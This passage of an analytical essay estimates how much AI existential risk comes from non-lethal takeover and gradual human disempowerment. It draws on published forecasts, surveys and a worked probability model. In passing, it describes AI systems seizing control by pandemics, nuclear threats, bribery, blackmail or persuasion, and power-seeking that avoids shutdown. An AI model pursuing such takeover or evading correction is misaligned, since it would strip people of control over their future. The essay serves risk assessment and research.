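A broader definition can be harder to apply. A California court can determine whether 51 people died, but it would struggle to decide whether humanity had lost meaningful influence over its future. If a law required developers to prevent something that vague, regulators might enforce it arbitrarily or not at all. RAND's team could estimate how much farmland 12,000 warheads would irradiate, but nobody has a comparable calculation for a government's dependence on AI.

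Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason for excluding persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues have measured AI's effect on opinions. It is still difficult to connect a shift of several points on an opinion scale to severe or irreversible harm.

Forecasts of permanent disempowerment are also hard to check. An organiser can check in 2100 whether the human population is below 5,000, but if AI systems were in charge then, nobody could be sure that people would never regain control. However, the tournament did not rely on checking its long-range forecasts. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. They could have used the same method for permanent disempowerment, if the definition was clear enough for participants to know what the others were forecasting.

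RAND presented its study as an assessment of extinction risk, not of all existential risk. The title includes the word "extinction", and Vermeer explicitly leaves out lesser catastrophes. Readers are mistaken when they treat the study as evidence that AI poses little existential risk of any kind.

Vermeer comes close to that mistake once, when he argues in Scientific American against shutting down AI development as a precaution. He says people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He may be right, but another reason for a shutdown is that people might survive and permanently lose control. A study limited to extinction can't show that this outcome is too unlikely or too mild to justify a shutdown.

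### Why fewer warheads would not be enough

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, because each would lower extinction risk whether or not AI was the cause. Boyd proposed a similar hedge against AI risk.

In Sienicki and Sienicki's equation, these measures reduce P(E and C). Fewer warheads make a catastrophic war less likely or less deadly. Early detection of a new virus gives people time to isolate themselves, which raises Q, the chance of avoiding an existential outcome once a catastrophe has begun. Neither measure reduces P(E and not C) much. Testing sewage for viruses can't detect that a ministry has lost the staff who could work without AI, and a treaty on warheads doesn't help shareholders judge an AI manager.

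In the example with 1,000 futures, halving the part with the catastrophe would reduce it from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent and the total from 2 to 1.6 per cent. Removing that part would still leave a total of 1.2 per cent. If viruses and nuclear war became impossible, a donor who used a weapon-based budget would see the whole 0.5 per cent risk from them disappear and might conclude that the problem was solved.

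Disarmament is a partial exception, because it could prevent takeovers that rely on nuclear threats. But it could also weaken people's ability to deter an AI, so its overall effect on non-lethal takeovers is uncertain.

An AI prevented from using one method might also choose another. If better surveillance made a pandemic useless as a weapon, a system still trying to take control might use bribery or blackmail instead. Some futures would then move from one part of the equation to the other, and the total would fall by less than the reduction in pandemic risk. Those futures would still be better for the people who survived.

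Vermeer's remaining recommendation is to invest in AI safety research, and he makes it even to readers who doubt that AI could cause extinction. Research that made AI systems less likely to seek power, or easier to correct, would reduce the chance of a takeover, with or without mass killing. It would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment when AI systems are obedient. To prevent that, people would also need to keep the staff, skills and legal powers to manage without those systems.

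## Put a number on the non-lethal share

### Christiano's forecast of 2023

In 2023 Paul Christiano published one of the few forecasts that treat AI takeover and mass death as separate events. He put the chance of takeover at 22 per cent. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Of those 20 points, 11 came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within the same ten years.

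The 46 per cent is the sum of the takeovers, the 9 points of other mass deaths, and 15 points for failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Subtraction gives the rest of the table:

| Irreversible failure | Most people die | Most people survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Other failures | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Total | 20 | 26 | 46 |

Of his 46 percentage points, 26, or 57 per cent, involve no mass death. A budget that counted only futures in which most people die would record 20 per cent instead of 46.

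Not all 26 points belong in an entry for AI control. By "most" he meant more than half, so the 26 include a takeover that killed a third of humanity, although that would exceed the 2022 forecasting tournament's threshold of a tenth. He counted only deaths in the first ten years, so the 26 could also include a takeover in which the AI killed people later. The 15 points for other failures could include a dictatorship run by people. They probably include gradual disempowerment too, but he gave no separate figure for it. An assessor can therefore take about 11 points for non-lethal takeover from this forecast, plus an unknown part of the 15.

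These are one person's guesses. Christiano said to treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33, 50 or 66 per cent to the same question on different days. Only his estimate of a 15 per cent chance that AI systems built by humans would take over had much to do with his job, and he advised people not to defer even to that.

### How many people a takeover would kill

Christiano's split implies that a takeover would kill most people about half the time. Greenblatt also arrived at about half in his notes for Redwood Research, but his figure is the expected share of people who die, which he reached by adding up causes of death. He put the chance of extinction within 300 years of a takeover at 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expected about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the total to about half.

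But although both figures are a half, Christiano estimated the chance that most people die, whereas Greenblatt estimated the average share of people who die. If every takeover killed 49 per cent of humanity, the average share would be 49 per cent, but the chance that most people die would be zero. Greenblatt also counts people as dead if an AI changes their minds so much, without their consent, that they become someone else. His estimate would therefore count living people as dead if an AI had rewired them to approve of its rule.

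In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin expects far more deaths. He thinks an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and either win or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids also keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

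Levin's estimates are 29 per cent for extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, 8 per cent for an AI that kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent for one that kills fewer than 1 per cent. If an AI takes over, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die. These figures are consistent if only the first two groups are takeovers. If half of people die in the second group, the average death toll is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, which is 89 per cent. On that reading, none of the 63 per cent is a takeover, so the estimate assigns no probability to a bloodless one. Levin's arguments give good reasons to doubt that an AI would stop halfway through killing everyone, but less reason to think it would start. In the airliner comparison, most accidents are harmless.

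The disagreement greatly changes the non-lethal share but doesn't affect the total. Starting from Christiano's 22 per cent chance of takeover, an assessor who thinks half of takeovers would spare most people counts 11 percentage points as non-lethal. An assessor who uses Levin's 89 per cent as the lethal share counts only about 2.4 points as non-lethal.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith reached his estimate by multiplying the probabilities of his premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. All the premises concern the period up to 2070. The systems he has in mind make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

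| Premise | Carlsmith's probability (2021) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that look attractive but would seek power | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in damaging ways, costing more than $1 trillion in all | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
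| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of these premises requires a weapon or a death. The fourth requires damage, but Carlsmith measures it in money, at a trillion dollars, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He lists biological and nuclear weapons among the means an AI might use, along with money, hacking, persuasion and social influence, and adds that an AI's main route to power could "rely heavily on peaceful means", such as selling useful services. His 5 per cent therefore covers both lethal and non-lethal takeovers, and an assessor cannot divide it between them from the premises alone.

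In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The estimate can change easily. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain and changes nothing else gets 9.9 per cent. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

Splitting an argument into steps can also bias the answer. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the product. They may also estimate later steps without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, the world would be in serious trouble, and the probability given to the next premise should reflect that. Carlsmith checked his result with a three-step version (65, 35 and 20 per cent) and again got about 5 per cent,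 though he admitted he was used to his own numbers by then.

He left out catastrophes that do not involve AI systems seeking power. Gradual human disempowerment with obedient AI systems is one of them, so it needs a separate estimate.

### Surveys that join the two outcomes

A survey of thousands of researchers might seem a better source than one person's multiplication. AI Impacts ran the largest in the autumn of 2023. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers took part, 15 per cent of those it contacted. Many of them estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in one of three versions:

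| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers can't be used to find the non-lethal share because the question joined extinction and disempowerment with "or". A researcher who answered 5 per cent might have meant a 5 per cent chance of extinction and no chance of disempowerment, or 0.5 per cent for extinction and 4.5 per cent for disempowerment. Some respondents may also have thought the word "similarly" excluded a future in which people are rich and comfortable but have no say.

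An assessor might try to separate the outcomes by subtracting a median forecast of extinction from the 5 per cent. That would be a mistake even if the same people had answered both questions. Suppose three researchers give these answers:

| Researcher | Extinction | Disempowerment of survivors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| B | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Median | 2% | 1% | 5% |

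Subtracting the medians gives 3 per cent for disempowerment, three times the true median. Subtracting the means does give the correct mean, but only if the same people answer both questions about the same period.

The results also depend on wording. The second version's median was twice as high as the first's, but its probability can't be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause these outcomes. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the group's answers can't all be reliable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also cites a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower numbers after seeing example odds of rare events. Scientific American's *AI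 Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the AI Impacts question for its framing.

News reports often left out the disempowerment half of the question. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* said AI might "wipe out humanity". AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the result more carefully as "something like human extinction", and notes that every respondent who finished the survey considered such outcomes in two different ways. Answers agreed across versions of the question, which makes it more likely that researchers do assign a probability of several per cent to *something* terrible, but doesn't show how many people they expect to be alive afterwards.

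Newer surveys have not solved the problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put the joined question to an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers. People who choose to attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most, and they were surveyed more than two years after the researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks experts, superforecasters and the public about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which leaves out bloodless takeovers.

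An earlier questionnaire, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came closer because it split the risk by scenario. Of the 135 researchers approached in 2021, 75 divided the risk among five scenarios and an "other" category. But the scenarios described how a catastrophe might happen, and one such as a takeover could leave most people alive or dead. A survey could estimate the non-lethal share by asking each person for three probabilities over the same period: extinction, permanent disempowerment with most people alive, and permanent disempowerment after mass death.

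### A worked estimate for gradual disempowerment

Neither Carlsmith's premises nor the surveys give a figure for gradual disempowerment, so an assessor has to build one. Four conditional steps are enough. The inputs below are illustrative and aren't taken from any survey or model. They cover the period up to 2070, to match Carlsmith's time frame, and a loss counts if it passes the point of no return by then.

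| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans become dispensable in the economy, government and defence | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Humans lose their influence through delegation, with most people alive | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| The loss is permanent | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| The future is much worse as a result | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| **Permanent disempowerment** (first three steps) | 0.15% | 4.5% | 38% |
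| **Existential catastrophe** (all four) | 0.045% | 2.7% | 30% |

The first step requires both capable AI and institutions that rely on it so heavily that they could carry on without most people's work. The low figure allows for the possibility that firms and governments adopt AI slowly or keep people in important jobs.

The second step also requires people to lose what they could keep without jobs: votes that officials respect, shares in companies, and the right to dismiss an AI manager. A low figure suits someone who thinks, like Davidson, that AI systems could serve their owners well. This figure also excludes rule by a few humans. The high figure suits someone who expects, like Kulveit and colleagues, that losses in the economy, politics and culture will reinforce one another.

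The third step requires a reason to expect the yearly chance of recovery to fall towards zero. For the fourth, someone who agrees with Barnett about AI successors would choose a low number, while someone who thinks self-government is most of what makes a future good could choose one well above 80 per cent.

The high result is about 670 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of twelve. Changing one step at a time shows where more evidence would help most:

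| Step changed, with the others at the middle values | Result with the low input | Result with the high input |
|---|---|---|
| Humans become dispensable | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Influence is lost | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| The loss is permanent | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| The future is much worse | 1.4% | 3.6% |

There is little evidence on the second and third steps, so their ranges are the widest and they matter most. Job figures and experiments with AI agents bear mainly on the first step. Studies of whether people can still overrule and replace the systems they rely on would do more to narrow the estimate.

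An assessor who is unsure which column is right should average the results of all three rather than use the middle one. Equal weights give an average of 11 per cent, nearly all of it from the high column. Averaging the inputs before multiplying them gives only 3.7 per cent, because it ignores the possibility that the steps are all likely or all unlikely together. Weights of 50, 40 and 10 per cent on the low, middle and high columns give an average result of 4.1 per cent. The average depends mostly on the weight given to the high column, so an assessor should publish that weight.

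Duvenaud is more pessimistic than the estimates in the high column. In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent. To get 75 per cent from four equally likely steps, each would have to be about 93 per cent likely. Such confidence is hard to square with his acknowledgement that he had no decisive argument against humans keeping a small share of the machines' income for ever, and that property rights might survive and keeping people alive might be cheap. His figure also covers a longer period and includes some futures in which people lose a contest with machines for land and energy, so it isn't an estimate of the non-lethal share.

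The total must include non-lethal takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment. If we take 10 per cent for Carlsmith's revised estimate and assume, as Christiano's figures imply, that half of takeovers spare most people, non-lethal takeovers contribute 5 per cent. Adding the middle estimate of 2.7 per cent for gradual disempowerment gives 7.7 per cent. With Carlsmith's original 5 per cent, the total would be about 5 per cent. Either total could be wrong by a factor of ten, so it is better to report "several per cent, on these inputs" than a decimal.

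### Errors in counting

Adding the two parts works only if no future appears in both. Some futures will seem to fit both, such as one in which people hand most decisions to AI over 30 years and an AI then seizes the rest. The assessor needs a rule for these cases, and could count them as takeovers if people could still have regained control just before the AI acted, and as gradual disempowerment if they had already lost every realistic means of doing so.

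Other lines of the risk budget can also be double-counted. Suppose an assessor gives engineered pandemics 3 per cent and AI takeover 5 per cent, and both figures include the same 1 point for futures in which an AI releases a pathogen to take control. The total for the two is 7 per cent, not 8. The shared point can go on either line, but only one. An advantage of putting it under AI, with a note of the method, is that it can stay there if the AI could have won by other means.

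Losing work is much more likely than losing control, and confusing the two can greatly inflate an estimate. Someone who thinks AI will probably replace most workers might enter 60 per cent for disempowerment, but mass job loss is at most evidence for the first of the four steps. On the middle inputs, only 7.5 per cent of the futures in which humans become dispensable lead to permanent disempowerment, and 4.5 per cent to existential catastrophe. Those percentages are invented too, but any reasonable estimate has to allow for the possibility that people lose their jobs but still control their governments.

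An estimate labelled "disempowerment" may also include extinction. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives human extinction as an example. Adding a separate extinction figure to a probability for that conclusion would count extinction twice, and using that probability as the non-lethal share would include futures with no survivors.

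An assessor also has to state what an estimate assumes about people's response. Christiano thought there was a 15 per cent chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, but about a 50 per cent chance if nobody tried to prevent it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects to giving a single probability of doom for this reason. Someone may give a high number because they think people can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think people can but won't, and those beliefs justify very different actions. A risk budget still needs one overall figure, but the assessor can add a second that assumes no further precautions. The difference between the two suggests how much the precautions would reduce the risk.

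Treating a few people's guesses as data is harder to avoid, because there is little else. Agreement among four forecasters is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measurements, because the forecasters read the same arguments and often each other's drafts. Carlsmith, for example, thanks Christiano for comments on his report. He also says that the people he discusses these questions with are mostly friends and colleagues, "*heavily* selected" for being worried about the issue. Averaging such guesses removes some individual errors but leaves any error the whole group shares. Other people also quote Greenblatt's percentages, though he calls his own notes "pretty low-effort".

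An assessor could instead use historical frequencies to constrain the guess. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes, meaning groups of past events similar enough to provide a starting estimate. He acknowledged that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented", so the assessor still has to guess which class is relevant, and the estimate depends heavily on that choice. Comparing AI to earlier labour-saving machines, which never ended human control, gives a very low starting figure, while comparing it to the arrival of a more capable species gives a much higher one.

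### The case for a figure near zero

Some well-informed people think all these numbers are far too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI worked through the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times as high, so the two groups disagreed about whether the danger is serious at all.

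David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most careful case against the takeover part. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore seek power.
3. They would seek so much that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

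The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders mostly argue for the first two. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that wanted some power might likewise care too much about other things to take everything.

He examines mathematical theorems that seem to show AI systems will seek power, and finds that some prove something weaker, such as a tendency to keep options open or avoid shutdown. Several reveal little about the choices human designers would make. The theorems also tend to describe systems clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or care about the reasons not to. Such systems might exist, but that claim needs an argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*,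 extends the criticism to the leading informal arguments and concludes that none supports a strong enough version of the claim that AI systems will seek power.

Researchers in the AI Impacts survey had related doubts. They estimated the chance that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median estimate below 50%.

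Thorstad's objection bears mainly on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. If an assessor cut the probability of each to 10 per cent and left the rest unchanged, Carlsmith's product would fall from 5.1 to about 0.2 per cent. Thorstad shows that nobody has established that AI systems would want total control. That is a reason to lower those probabilities, but a weaker reason to put them near zero, because a gap in an argument is not evidence that its conclusion is false.

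His objection also has little effect on gradual disempowerment. A sceptic about that route can start from Jedlička's point about resistance and Davidson's about ownership, which bear on the second and third steps of the worked estimate. By using the low inputs for those steps and the middle inputs for the others, the sceptic gets 0.18 per cent without having to deny that AI will be able to do nearly all human work.

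A figure near zero is therefore reasonable, but it is hard to be very confident in it. Suppose an assessor gives an 80 per cent chance that the sceptics are right and the non-lethal share is 0.1 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it is the 7.7 per cent total. The combined estimate is 1.6 per cent. To bring it below 0.2 per cent, the assessor would have to be about 99 per cent sure that the sceptics are right.

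Sceptics can fairly object that anyone could raise the average by publishing a frightening forecast, and that an assessor who gave weight to every such forecast would end up worried about everything. The weight therefore has to depend on how good the arguments are. Someone persuaded by Thorstad could give the takeover figures very little weight, but would still need a separate reason to dismiss the gradual route.
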